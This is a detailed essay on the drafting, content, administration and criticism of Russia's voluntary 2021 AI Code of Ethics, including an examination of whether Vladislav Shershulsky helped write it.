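# Vladislav Shershulsky and the drafting of Russia's 2021 AI Code of Ethics

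## The code and Vladislav Shershulsky

Russia's AI Code of Ethics is a voluntary set of principles for people and organisations that create, introduce or use artificial intelligence. An industry association, a government analytical centre and a ministry sponsored the code and presented it on 26 October 2021, and the first organisations signed it that day. By 2025 more than 900 had joined, according to *From Principles to Practice*, an article promoting the code.

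The evidence does not establish that Vladislav Shershulsky helped draft the code, which does not name its drafters. The clearest dated trace of Shershulsky in Russian AI ethics is an announcement of an online discussion almost a year before the code's first signatures. The announcement appeared in *Digital economy* (2020), a bulletin from MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university.

### What the code covers

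The code exists in Russian, as *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, and in an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. It applies only to civil AI, not military AI, and only to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already settle.

This second limit makes the code something of a stopgap. Around 2020, an interviewee told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Russia had only a national AI strategy running to 2030 and a recently adopted "concept" for regulating AI and robotics. A schedule of about 80 further legal acts was in preparation, covering matters such as personal data, civil liability and the rules that kept AI out of particular industries. Each act would reduce what the code covered once it came into force.

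The drafters also included duties that companies already have by law, whether or not they sign the code. One principle requires people working with AI to know and obey Russian law, and another repeats the duty to comply with the law on personal data.

Jan Kleijssen, a director at the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, made a standard objection to documents of this type at a Moscow conference on 8 December 2020. Kleijssen argued that ethical standards for AI do not bind anyone, so courts do not use them to protect people, and they give businesses no legal protection either. MGIMO's *AI Global Dimension* (2021), which summarises the conference, reports these remarks as being about such standards in general. The Russian code did not yet exist, but the objection fits it well, because the code covers matters on which a court would have no statute to apply.

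The principles address "AI actors", a broad group that includes developers, customers, data suppliers, experts who test or evaluate models, manufacturers, organisations that run the finished systems, and people who write standards, manuals and regulations for AI. It also includes anyone else whose actions could affect what a system does. Foreign persons count if they take part in a system's life cycle in Russia or supply goods and services to people there, so a foreign software company selling AI products to Russian customers would be an AI actor. Such a company would have an obvious reason to care what the code contained, but that is not evidence that any of its staff helped to write it.

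The definition of an AI actor covers those the principles are meant for, but only signatories agree to follow them.

### The principles

The code has 23 numbered principles in six groups. The first group makes human interests and rights the main priority of AI development, and this human-centred approach is the code's central test of whether an AI actor behaves ethically. It has some unusual consequences for developers, who should try to foresee, while building a system, whether it could damage people's cognitive abilities, and should not deliberately build systems that do. They should also preserve people's freedom to make their own decisions.

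The non-discrimination principle is weaker than its title suggests. Under the code, AI actors should check that their algorithms and datasets do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. Much algorithmic bias is accidental, as when a model learns from records of unfair past decisions. For such bias, the code only recommends creating and using methods that detect discrimination by race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social and economic status or details of private life. The code also does not count different rules for different groups of users as discrimination if the AI actor openly declares them.

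Risk assessment is in the same group and is also a recommendation. For critical applications, the drafters welcome assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, but only "in special cases" and only where it would not compromise the system's security or the developer's trade secrets.

The second group, the longest with nine principles, concerns responsibility in creating and using AI. Its organising idea is that AI actors should give attention to ethics in proportion to the risk, based on both the likelihood and the size of a possible harm. If an AI actor can reasonably foresee morally unacceptable consequences, it should prevent or limit them. Nobody should use AI to harm life, health, property or the environment. Users should learn that they are dealing with a machine when their rights or critical areas of their lives are at stake, and should be able to end the interaction. AI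 actors should protect personal data and guard their systems against interference, and they may set up voluntary certification schemes.

The last principle in this group is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs", meaning AI systems that make themselves more capable, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The text under the title covers universal or "strong" AI, meaning systems without a narrow field of use, and doesn't mention self-improvement. It recommends that AI actors cooperate in identifying ways to create strong AI and in preventing the threats it could pose. It also calls for state control of the use of strong AI.

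Under the third group, AI actors should provide human supervision suited to the system's purpose and should not hand over responsible moral choice to a machine. A person should be able to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". The English translation is garbled here because two sentences have run together and part of one is missing. The Russian is clear that a human must always answer for all the consequences of a system's operation, and that "human" includes a legal entity that Russian law recognises as responsible, so a company can be answerable even when no individual is.

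The fourth group has two principles. AI actors must use a system for its stated purpose and in its prescribed field, and they should encourage safe and ethical AI, taking national priorities into account. The English heading refers only to using AI where it benefits people. The Russian heading also includes using it as intended, which is the subject of the first principle.

The code's fifth group mixes ethics with industrial policy. Its heading places the interests of AI development above those of competition. Some of its provisions describe good professional practice. Developers should compare systems using reliable and comparable information, keep up their skills, and tell one another about critical vulnerabilities before these spread. The rest concern building up a Russian AI sector through better access to data, public national repositories of software libraries and models, open national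 frameworks, and investment from Russian private investors and funds.

The sixth group calls for transparency and truthfulness about what AI can do. Under it, AI actors should give users credible information about a system's benefits, harms and limits, and help the public understand the ethics of using AI.

The Russian text is the better guide to how demanding the code is, because the English translation is firmer in several places. Long-term monitoring of risks is recommended in the Russian version, but in the English one AI actors "should" do it. The principle on fair comparisons between systems and much of the passage on sharing resources change in the same way. Under the Russian version of the information security principle, AI actors have to help inform users about security rules, while under the English version they "must" inform them. The English version is still not binding, since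 signatories in either language agree only to follow recommendations, but it makes the code look stricter abroad than it is in Russia.

### The sponsoring bodies

The AI Alliance is the Russian industry association whose members developed the code. Its interest is the easiest of the three to identify. The code makes it the secretariat of the Commission, which considers applications to join and keeps the register of signatories, so the association also helps to administer the principles it produced. An industry that writes the first norms for an area without legislation may also be able to shape later legislation. The code does not state this motive, which is inferred from the arrangement. The fifth group of principles is consistent with it, since it favors cooperation among developers and calls for investment.

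The Ministry of Economic Development was running the federal project for AI. At the December 2020 conference Rustam Tikhonov, who headed the ministry's department for strategic development and innovation, described the project's six parts: research, legal regulation, software, data, hardware, and training combined with public awareness. The code's principles on access to data, professional competence, support for research and public awareness overlap with much of that list and would have served the ministry's programme. A voluntary document could also address questions that the planned legislation did not yet cover.

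The aims of the Analytical Center for the Government of the Russian Federation, which supported the drafting, are harder to identify. The code mentions neither the Center nor the ministry, and nothing in it indicates what the Center wanted. Because the Center serves the government as a whole, it may have been interested in coordinating policy, though this is a guess.

None of the three was acting entirely on its own initiative. MGIMO reports that Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential directorate for information technology, told the same conference that work on a Russian code was beginning on the President's instructions and would rely on the professional community. That phrase could cover many people, including specialists at foreign companies.

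### Who Shershulsky is

The October 2020 bulletin came from MGIMO's department of digital economy and artificial intelligence, which was about to open a discussion club. The first session, planned for 30 October over Zoom, was to cover the role of ethics throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The department announced two speakers, "Vladislav Shershulsky (Microsoft)" and Andrey Ignatyev of MGIMO, with its head, Anna Abramova, as moderator. The club's page, also published by MGIMO, lists the same people.

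The word in brackets is the only biographical detail available. It links Shershulsky to Microsoft in October 2020, but does not give a profession or post, or show whether Shershulsky worked for the company's Russian subsidiary or another part of it. It also does not show who employed Shershulsky in 2021, the most important year for the code.

The invitation is also weak evidence of any official standing. The same bulletin lists Microsoft among the department's partners, and the company had run a student hackathon that summer in which the department's master's students competed. A Microsoft speaker was a natural choice for a new club, whether or not that speaker had anything to do with government policy. MGIMO records that the other two participants, Abramova and Ignatyev, both sat on the AI ethics committee of Russia's UNESCO commission and belonged to a group preparing the Russian position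 for Council of Europe talks on AI. It mentions no expert body for Shershulsky. Abramova later became a member of the Commission, according to the membership list of the *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, but taking part in the same Zoom event does not show that Shershulsky did too.

Other people represented Microsoft at the department's next events. Ekaterina Lipova, the data protection officer of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary, spoke on AI ethics and standardisation at the December 2020 conference. MGIMO's *AI 2021* (2021) lists Elza Ganeeva, from the subsidiary's government relations staff, on the programme of a round table on 22 April 2021, with a talk on a "Responsible AI governance model". Shershulsky does not appear in the documents for either event. This does not show that he had left the company or the subject, since large firms send different people to different events, but what Lipova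 and Ganeeva presented cannot be treated as his opinion.

Spelling adds some uncertainty because a list of participants could give the Russian surname, Шершульский, in English as Shershulsky, Shershulskiy or Shershulski.

The wording of the code does not show whether Shershulsky influenced it, because many specialists were making the same points. The October session was about ethics across the life cycle of AI systems, and the Russian text of the code applies to "all stages of the life cycle". But at the December conference Viveka Bonde, who was editing an international technical report on AI ethics, also stressed the need to consider ethics at every stage from data collection to deployment. Yury Tsvetkov of Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, argued there for ethical certification and for leaving the most important decisions to human beings, and the code has provisions close to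 both.

The written announcements give the topic of the October session but not what either speaker argued, so they don't show Shershulsky's own views on AI ethics or regulation. The club's page links to YouTube recordings of its sessions, which would be the place to start.

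## How the code was drafted and who is recorded as taking part

The drafting took less than eleven months, from a presidential request in December 2020 to the signing on 26 October 2021. The earliest dated report of a public discussion of the text is from 16 September 2021, less than six weeks before the signing. Most chances to change the wording therefore probably came earlier, inside the AI Alliance, where few people are publicly named as having worked on the text.

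### Company rules and the President's request

Three Russian companies already had their own AI ethics rules, according to a supplement on AI that the business daily Kommersant (2021) published a month after the signing. They were Sberbank, a state-controlled bank; Yandex, the search company; and ABBYY, which makes text-recognition software. Sberbank and Yandex went on to develop the national code as members of the Alliance, so they probably brought their own rules with them. Kommersant doesn't describe those rules, so it's hard to tell how much of them passed into the code.

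Sberbank also had an AI ethics committee, which Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the bank's executive board, called one of its most difficult committees. He also said that large corporations had lost customers and seen their shares fall over the ethical side of introducing AI. This is a commercial reason for wanting a code, and it would apply to a foreign software company as much as to a Russian bank.

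Kommersant counted 35 large companies around the world with their own codes. The Russian drafters could have borrowed from any of these codes without meeting the companies' staff, so a resemblance between the Russian code and a Microsoft document would not show that a Microsoft employee took part.

Vladimir Putin asked for a national code in December 2020. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko later recalled that Putin had asked the AI community to write an internal code for itself, according to HSE University in Moscow. The national AI strategy and the federal AI project had already provided for such a document, according to Kommersant. Sofia Zakharova, the presidential official, announced on 8 December that work was beginning and promised openness and the greatest possible involvement of scientists, software companies and government bodies, according to MGIMO.

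Shershulsky was listed as a speaker at an MGIMO discussion planned for 30 October 2020, more than a month before Zakharova's announcement. Unless an unpublicised draft was already circulating, nobody at that session could have been commenting on the code's text. An idea from the session could still have reached the drafters later, for instance through someone else who was there, but nobody has documented this happening.

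Microsoft's Ekaterina Lipova spoke in a session of the December conference that ended with what MGIMO calls an active discussion of AI ethics at the national level and in international organisations. MGIMO doesn't report who spoke in that discussion or what they proposed, though it would have been a natural moment for Microsoft to offer help with the code.

### Inside the AI Alliance

In an English introduction to the code, the association (AI Alliance Russia in English) names six members behind the document: Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, the social media company VK, Sber (Sberbank's brand name), the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund. It says the scientific community and public institutions also took part. Microsoft is not among the six, so a Microsoft employee would have had to take part as an outside expert.

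Andrey Neznamov is the person most visibly associated with the code. He ran Sber's centre for AI regulation and headed the Alliance's working group on regulation. He spoke for the code at both of the public discussions described below and later chaired the Commission. The working group is the most likely to have settled the detailed wording, but this is an inference from his positions, and the Alliance has not said who wrote which clause.

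HSE University, which is not one of the Alliance's member companies, reports that Ruslan Ibragimov, its director of legal research, and other university representatives took part in discussing and developing the code at the Alliance. This is the most specific statement available about an outside expert, but HSE has an obvious interest in advertising its role, and the statement doesn't connect Ibragimov with any particular provision.

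Ibragimov's description of the code is somewhat stronger than its text. He said that it "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of the risks of AI systems, whereas the code says only that third-party assessment is welcome in special cases. He may have argued for a firmer clause and lost, or he may just have been summarizing loosely on a day of celebration.

Accounts differ on how much the state bodies wrote. Kommersant names the Alliance and the Analytical Center as the developers. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021) says the Alliance developed the code with the "support" of the Center and the Ministry of Economic Development, while AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber* says the Alliance's members developed it "together with" both bodies. The difference matters because either body could have invited its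 own specialists. None of these accounts names an employee of the Center or the ministry as a drafter.

Official participation figures are far larger than the handful of people named. Chernyshenko said that about 500 experts helped develop the code, while the Alliance claims in its introduction that the code's authors discussed it with more than 1,000. The two figures may measure different things, since discussing a text is easier than developing it. But 500 people can't all have drafted a 12-page document in any ordinary sense, so even the smaller figure must include many who only commented or attended a meeting.

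### The two public discussions

The Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament, hosted the round table that the Alliance reported on 16 September 2021. Irina Rukavishnikova, first deputy chair of its committee on constitutional legislation, was pleased that one of the first public discussions of the text was taking place there. She mainly argued that legislators had to take a direct part in defining AI in law. She said that having a code did not solve the problem, and that its principles should shape legislation and how officials enforce it.

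Neznamov agreed that common approaches to AI needed a place in the law, but put more weight on the usefulness of ethical recommendations for developing the technology. His position is compatible with Rukavishnikova's, which concerned what should follow the code. The Alliance's report does not record her asking to change any clause. It describes developers, businesses and state bodies as taking part in the wider consultation, but does not explain how they could submit amendments or who decided whether to accept them.

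The Alliance did not date its report of the other meeting, at the Civic Chamber, a consultative body meant to represent the public in dealings with the state. AI Alliance Russia's overview page, *AI Ethics Code*, lists this item below the Federation Council item. The list otherwise seems to run from newest to oldest, which suggests that the Civic Chamber met first. But the page also places the Civic Chamber meeting in the "final rounds of public discussion". Both could be true if the whole consultation lasted only a few weeks, which would have left little time for rewriting.

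At the Civic Chamber, Alexander Kraynov, who headed Yandex's machine intelligence laboratory, argued that a code was needed because AI systems now carry out tasks that affect millions of people, so a single mistake does far more damage than it once did. "We need restraining mechanisms," he said. Yandex was helping to write the code, but the Alliance's report does not record Kraynov saying which mechanisms the company wanted.

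The audience included experts from leading Russian IT companies, state officials, researchers and public figures. The Alliance names only Kraynov and Neznamov.

### Traces of an earlier text

No earlier draft has turned up, but Neznamov's summary of the principles at the Civic Chamber gives some idea of what it contained. He said AI technologies "can and should be implemented immediately where they would benefit people". The final Russian heading, as Kommersant reports it, also calls for introducing AI where it will benefit people, but it omits "immediately" and adds that AI should be used for its intended purpose.

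This makes the principle more cautious, and Kraynov argued for more caution at the same meeting. But it would be a mistake to credit Kraynov with the change, because Neznamov was speaking rather than reading out a clause, and the report's English translator may have introduced the word "immediately".

A second difference, a little easier to trace, is that Neznamov said people should get truthful information about the "successes and failures" of AI in use, while the final heading on transparency, as Kommersant reports it, does not mention failures. It covers AI's level of development, capabilities and risks. But a graphic printed beside Kommersant's article mentions both successes and failures. The graphic also lists eight principles, while the code has six groups. The extra two are that AI and its ethics have no borders, and that ethical principles develop as new knowledge and challenges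 appear.

The graphic's wording is close enough to Neznamov's that both may come from the same earlier list. If so, the drafters cut eight headings to six and dropped an explicit reference to failures, which companies would have least wanted to publicise. It is also possible that someone at the Alliance wrote the eight points as publicity and that they were never headings in a draft.

The English translation may also preserve older wording. The opening of the *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* refers to "all stages" of creating and using AI, where the Russian *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* has all stages "of the life cycle". If the translator worked from an earlier Russian draft, the firmer English verbs might be left over from a stricter text that the drafters later softened. But careless translation would also explain such differences, and the English version has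 enough other slips to make that the simpler explanation.

### The signing forum

TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reports that the signing took place at the news agency's Moscow premises, during a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". The organisations signed a finished document, so arguments at the forum could affect only a later revision. Tatyana Matveeva, head of the presidential directorate where Zakharova worked, said that the code should stay open to revision as technology developed.

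Matveeva also said that signing would balance the interests of Russian and foreign companies in the AI market and help Russian developers win acceptance abroad. Officials evidently had foreign companies in mind, but Matveeva did not claim that they had consulted any.

According to Kommersant, participants at the forum still disagreed about whom the ethics were for. Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, argued that a start-up fits into a production chain belonging to large corporations and the state, so it should ignore ethics, leave those questions to the larger bodies, and look for profit and a stable business model. Andrzej Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft replied that a company buying a product has to be sure it will do no harm. Alexander Khanin of MTS added that a start-up without basic ethics could not reach a high valuation. The code is in line with Arshavsky and Khanin's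 position, because its definition of an AI actor makes no exception for small developers.

Kraynov returned to errors with a more technical argument. An unprejudiced developer may still produce a discriminatory system because the training data contain unnoticed correlations. A telephone number or name left in the data by accident can reveal a person's country or nationality, and the algorithm will adapt to it. Kraynov recommended tools that check a system's decisions for possible discrimination. The final text recommends such tools, but its check for intentional discrimination would miss the unintended kind in Kraynov's main example. If Yandex pressed the point during drafting, it got only part of what it wanted.

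Alexander Tormasov, rector of Innopolis University, wanted a series of tests to support every claim that a technology is ethical. A lending algorithm, for example, would have to give acceptable results whatever the applicant's sex or nationality. Different people would write the tests, run them, update them and check compliance, and a special commission would judge which results were morally acceptable. The code allows for voluntary certification but includes no procedure this detailed.

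Ildar Skrizhalin, who ran the Russian business of Thales DIS, part of a French technology group, spoke about discrimination by facial recognition at automated border gates. His presence shows that staff of foreign companies could join the public debate, but not whether they had access to the drafting. Kommersant does not describe him as a drafter.

Microsoft does not appear among the signatories that HSE University and Kommersant name, but neither list is complete. Of the two, only HSE University includes MGIMO and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, and only Kommersant includes Skoltech and the security company InfoWatch. Kommersant also says that eight more organisations joined at a conference in November, but names seven. An organisation could also sign without having helped draft the code, and an expert could help draft it even if their employer never signed.

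### What would show that Shershulsky took part

No account of the drafting found so far names Shershulsky. Eleven web searches for the name in Russian and English, one search of Wikipedia and one of recent news found no link to the drafting, but they could easily have missed one. Seven of the eleven paired the name with Microsoft, which would not help if Shershulsky had changed employer by 2021. A search for the surname alone returned only similar names, so it missed even the MGIMO bulletin. Nobody searched separately for working-group lists or drafts. The lack of results is therefore only weak evidence against Shershulsky's involvement.

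A membership list for Neznamov's working group would be the most useful single document, because it would show whether Shershulsky was in a position to propose wording. But a member can attend every meeting without changing the text, so written comments on a draft would be better evidence of influence. A reader could compare a dated comment with the versions before and after it to see whether the drafters took up a suggestion, and a covering note might show why they refused one.

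Meeting reports are much weaker evidence. Shershulsky could have been in the audience at the Federation Council or the Civic Chamber, since the Alliance names only two speakers at each. Attending would make him a participant in the consultation but not a drafter, particularly so late in the process. Press quotations are also weak evidence of drafting. Kommersant prominently quoted Somov telling start-ups to ignore ethics, which does not suggest that he wrote the code.

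A statement by Shershulsky would be good evidence that he took part if it described particular meetings or clauses. A line in a biography saying he had "taken part in developing" the code would be much weaker, because by Chernyshenko's count several hundred people could say the same. It is quite plausible that a Microsoft specialist with an interest in AI ethics was one of them, but nothing else currently supports the idea. No argument by Shershulsky about the draft is known, so there is no reply to report and no clause to compare with it.

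The Alliance should know who sat in the working group, and it or the Analytical Center may still have the successive drafts, the comments received and the list of names behind the figure of 500. Attendance lists or recordings from the two public discussions would show whether Shershulsky attended. Microsoft's Russian subsidiary would have known whether it sent comments and who signed them.

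## What the voluntary principles require and how they have been applied

An organisation that signs the code takes on very few obligations. The code has no penalty for ignoring its recommendations, and its rules on applying the principles mostly give signatories ways to talk to one another and to officials.

### Joining

An organisation applies to the Commission, which coordinates the signatories. At first, applicants emailed the Alliance a scan of a completed form, according to AI Alliance Russia. They now electronically sign an online form on the code's website. The Commission considers the application and enters the organisation in a public register.

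The *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* sets no criteria for accepting or refusing applicants, who don't have to show that their systems already meet its principles. Being on the register therefore shows that a signatory has promised to follow the principles, but doesn't show that it does so. The Commission was formed in May 2022, so for about seven months the code had signatories but no body to apply it.

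Each signatory then appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for applying the code inside the organisation and is its contact on ethical questions. The code recommends making the appointment on joining or within two months. It doesn't require the officer to be senior, qualified or independent of the people building the systems, and it gives the officer no power to stop a project. In a small company the officer could be the developer whose work most needs checking. *From Principles to Practice* presents these officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian model. They may well be its most useful part, since a named colleague is harder to ignore than a document, but their usefulness depends heavily on the employer.

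Officers can also set up an internal ethics commission for the more controversial cases. A shared public collection of "best and/or worst practices" for dealing with ethical problems is optional too. The Commission has a working group for the collection, whose stated task is to gather and analyse best practices. The task description does not mention worst practices, from which other developers might learn more.

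### When a signatory breaks a principle

One of the code's firmer principles is that AI actors must use a system for its stated purpose. A retailer that signed the code would break this principle if it bought a system built to rank job applicants and used it to decide which existing staff to dismiss.

The ethics officer should be the first to object, and could take the matter to the internal ethics commission if the retailer has one. Under the code, neither can overrule management.

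A dismissed employee could write to the Commission through the code's website, which has a form for reporting unethical uses of AI. AI Alliance Russia promises there that the Commission will review each message and reply. The reply might embarrass the retailer, but the code gives the Commission no power to demand documents, order the retailer to stop or award compensation. It also doesn't provide for removing a signatory from the register.

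Another working group draws up criteria for complying with the code and assesses whether signatories meet them. It could find that the retailer had broken the principle, but the code specifies no consequence for that.

The code's closest equivalent to a sanction is a sentence saying that joining and following it "may be taken into account" in support measures and in dealings with AI actors. For example, a state fund might reject the retailer's grant application, or a business partner might choose another company. Both could also ignore the breach, and the code doesn't specify whose finding they should rely on.

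If the dismissals were illegal under labour law, the employee could go to court whether or not the retailer had signed the code.

Some principles are so soft that it's hard to say what would violate them. One example is the recommendation to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. In a later answer to a question about this, the Commission called disclosure desirable but opposed a universal requirement, because disclosure may be unjustified in some situations and unnecessary when it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine.

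### The argument over voluntary rules

No statement by Shershulsky about the code's voluntary status has been found, and the MGIMO session planned for October 2020 was too early to include one. Those who argued publicly about the code's voluntary status were speaking for themselves or their own organisations.

Ruslan Ibragimov, an HSE lawyer, took part in the Alliance's discussions of the draft. Two months before the signing, Ibragimov, Elena Suragina and D. Churilova (2021) published *Ethics and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, in which they argued that ethics had high potential for regulating AI together with law and technical standards. Their argument supports supplementing binding rules with ethical ones, not replacing them. Suragina, who works for MTS, later joined four of the Commission's working groups.

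The Alliance describes the code as "soft law", meaning rules without legal force, that balances state regulation. It tells businesses that signing should strengthen a developer's reputation and its customers' confidence, give it early warning of what worries users and the state, and help it put its own position to the state. One reasonable argument for soft law is that companies may discuss a problem more openly when they aren't admitting to an offence. But a lobby would also want a channel for putting the industry's position to the government.

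To show why a code is needed, the Alliance cites a recruiting tool that favoured men because of patterns in past hiring data, and a healthcare system that chose patients for extra care mainly by their financial situation. Both look like cases of accidental bias, where the code is weakest, so they support a stricter code more than they support this one.

*Trajectories of Discussion on AI Ethics* (MGIMO AI Centre, 2022) describes developers as wanting a balanced, human-centred approach without hard restrictions on the technology.

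*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022) is much more critical of where this preference led. Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime interviewed 50 policymakers, AI company representatives and academics in Russia for the paper. They concluded that the country's big technology companies had strongly influenced its approach to AI, and had seen a chance to avoid oversight by "washing out" concrete measures from the policy. This left a set of unenforceable ethical principles and an industry that regulated itself.

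Papyshev and Yarime call this a "regulatory gift". The government deliberately spared the industry stricter rules because it thought that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. This differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the regulator to serve its interests, because the state had its own reasons for the policy. One was protectionist, as lifting regulatory barriers for local companies was part of a wider effort to protect the Russian IT sector against sanctions. The policy also risks allowing "ethics washing", where a company advertises its principles without changing what it does.

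The fifty interviews are substantial evidence of how the policy came about, particularly since they included the companies, but weaker evidence of its effects. An opportunity for ethics washing doesn't show how many signatories took it, and the article appeared in December 2022, when the Commission had been working for only seven months.

A later decision by the central bank supports the part of the argument about the state, because it shows that officials can prefer voluntary rules even when they have the power to impose binding ones. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) announced a separate ethics code for finance, which is also only advisory, although the bank supervises the institutions that received it. The bank chose soft regulation after studying regulation abroad and discussing practice with market participants.

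Olga Savvina (2025), a philosopher at RUDN University in Moscow, doubts that such codes can work. In *Ethical codes of AI development and use*, she compared the Russian code with three international documents: the Asilomar principles, the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. She argues that people will always break ethical codes more often than laws because morality has no sanctions. She still sees a use for codes, since they can declare values and set a direction, but their rules have to be possible to follow. For example, a code for military pilots would hardly forbid every action that could lead to a death, and one for university lecturers shouldn't ban failing marks just because they might hurt a student's self-esteem.

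Savvina thinks AI codes fail this test mainly because they promise benefits to all humanity while not addressing war, where armies already use AI. Her example is SMASH, an Israeli aiming system that tracks a target chosen by the operator and fires when a hit is most likely. The Russian code does slightly better than the other three because it alone acknowledges military uses, though only to exclude them. The exclusion avoids the contradiction but leaves a gap, since developers can adapt the same image-recognition software for a warehouse or a weapon.

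Savvina's other main argument is Marxist. If rich countries depend on exploiting poorer ones, as Rosa Luxemburg held, then AI can't benefit everyone while capitalism lasts. This will persuade only readers who accept the theory, and it has little bearing on whether a particular bank can test its lending algorithm for bias. Savvina also reads the code as promoting universal values more than national priorities. That fits the first group of principles but not the fifth, which refers to national repositories and Russian investors.

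### The Commission and its members

In April 2026 the code's website listed 23 members of the Commission. The chairman, Andrey Neznamov, and the executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, are both managers at Sberbank. A complaint about Sberbank would therefore go to a body chaired by one of its own managers, and the code has no rule on conflicts of interest. Alexander Kraynov of Yandex heads the working group on best practices. Most of the other members come from universities, smaller technology companies and industry associations, and one comes from the Analytical Center.

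Of the seven working groups, three deal with the code as a whole (risk assessment, best practices and how well signatories apply it) and four cover medicine, education, justice and journalism. The Commission has issued recommendations on self-driving cars, digital services, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations. The Alliance has also produced a separate ethics code for AI in medicine and a white paper on AI ethics.

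This is more activity than a purely symbolic code would need, but there is no sign of enforcement. About half of the 50 events listed on the site are signings or announcements of new signatories, and none is a finding that a signatory broke a principle. A promotional page might leave out such a finding, but publishing one would be one of the few penalties available.

Neither Shershulsky nor anyone listed as working for Microsoft is on the Commission or in any of its working groups. He is also not among the 38 people named on the site as members of the International Expert Council, a body of 40 specialists from 23 countries.

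These absences are some evidence, because the lists are long and include many people with minor roles. Anna Abramova, who was to moderate the October 2020 session, co-heads the risk assessment group, and an Andrey Ignatyev, probably the session's other speaker, belongs to the education group. So people from the same circle did help apply the code, but Shershulsky apparently was not among them.

But the lists show the membership in 2026, and a vote in July 2024 had already changed the Commission, so someone who served from 2022 to 2024 might not appear on them. The lists also leave out most signatories' ethics officers, a role Shershulsky could have held without joining any of these bodies. The white paper's credits (2025) name Kraynov as scientific editor and Fokina and Irina Cheremnykh, both of Sberbank, as editors, followed by a longer list of contributors.

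The newest body is the Advisory Council, which the Alliance seems to have set up after September 2025 and which takes questions about the moral side of technology. The *AI Ethics Advisory Council* page lists 30 members. Of these, 23 are Fokina and all but one of the Commission's members, and the other seven are five people from Russian Orthodox institutions, a rabbi and a mufti. The Council has no stated power over signatories either. Shershulsky is not listed; the only Vladislav on the page is Vladislav Arkhipov, a lawyer at St Petersburg State University who also sits on the Commission.

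### How many have signed

The number of signatories passed 200 in 2023 and 400 by the summer of 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia: 423 organizations sign AI Code of Ethics* reported an announcement of 18 September 2024 from the National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development, a government body. According to the Alliance, the 423 organisations joined at a mass signing, which would make 423 the number of new signatories rather than the running total.

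The later figures fit the Alliance's version better. Adding 423 to the earlier 400 gives more than 820. The ceremonies the Alliance lists over the following months, most with 6 to 33 new signatories, would bring the total to about the 900 reported in 2025. If 423 had been the total, nearly 500 more organisations would have had to join with hardly any publicity.

By April 2026 the register had 1,294 entries. Growth on this scale shows that the code is well known and that organisations see some advantage in signing, but it is much weaker evidence of how they behave. Several hundred joined at a single congress, which suggests that many signed without a long internal review.

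More than 50 of the signatories in 2025 were international companies. AI Alliance Russia has an international edition of the code for organisations abroad, with the same joining rules. This edition replaces references to Russian law with "national legislation" and leaves a blank where the Russian edition names the Alliance as the Commission's administrator, so another country could presumably write in its own organisation.

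### The 2026 law

Russia now has a binding AI law, though it is narrower and friendlier than the industry might have feared. The government rewrote the bill in June 2026 to move from strict regulation towards stimulating the industry, according to *New Version of AI Bill Prepared in Russia* by the state broadcaster RT (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July, and Vladimir Putin had signed it by 26 July.

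The State Duma (2026) announced in *Law on the Development of AI Technologies Passed* that the law puts a basic definition of AI into Russian legislation. Irina Rukavishnikova had called for such a definition at the Federation Council in 2021. The law also creates two categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national", whose developers receive state support. Dmitry Goncharuk (2026), in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Putin Signs Framework Law on Regulating AI*, explains that sovereign models can contain only Russian components, while national models can also use open foreign ones. Both must comply with the law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Training Russian models on publicly available material will not infringe copyright.

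Much of this resembles the gift that Papyshev and Yarime described, now written into statute, but developers also acquire duties. Audio and video generated by large models must be labelled, which goes further than the code's recommendation on telling users about AI. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, while the labelling rule and the other duties on developers start on 1 March 2027, according to *Russian State Duma Passes AI Regulation Bill* (Xinhua, 2026). The government still has to write the detailed regulations, and Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's chairman, said that deputies would have to revisit the main provisions before the end of the year.

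None of these accounts describes a change to the code's voluntary status. The code is a stopgap and will give way to the new law on some questions about large models. The law covers only "large foundation models", a phrase Sergey Kuznetsov (2026) quotes from it in *Putin Signs Law Laying the Legal Basis for AI*, published by the state news outlet Vesti. The code would still apply to older or more specialised systems, such as a typical program for ranking job applicants.
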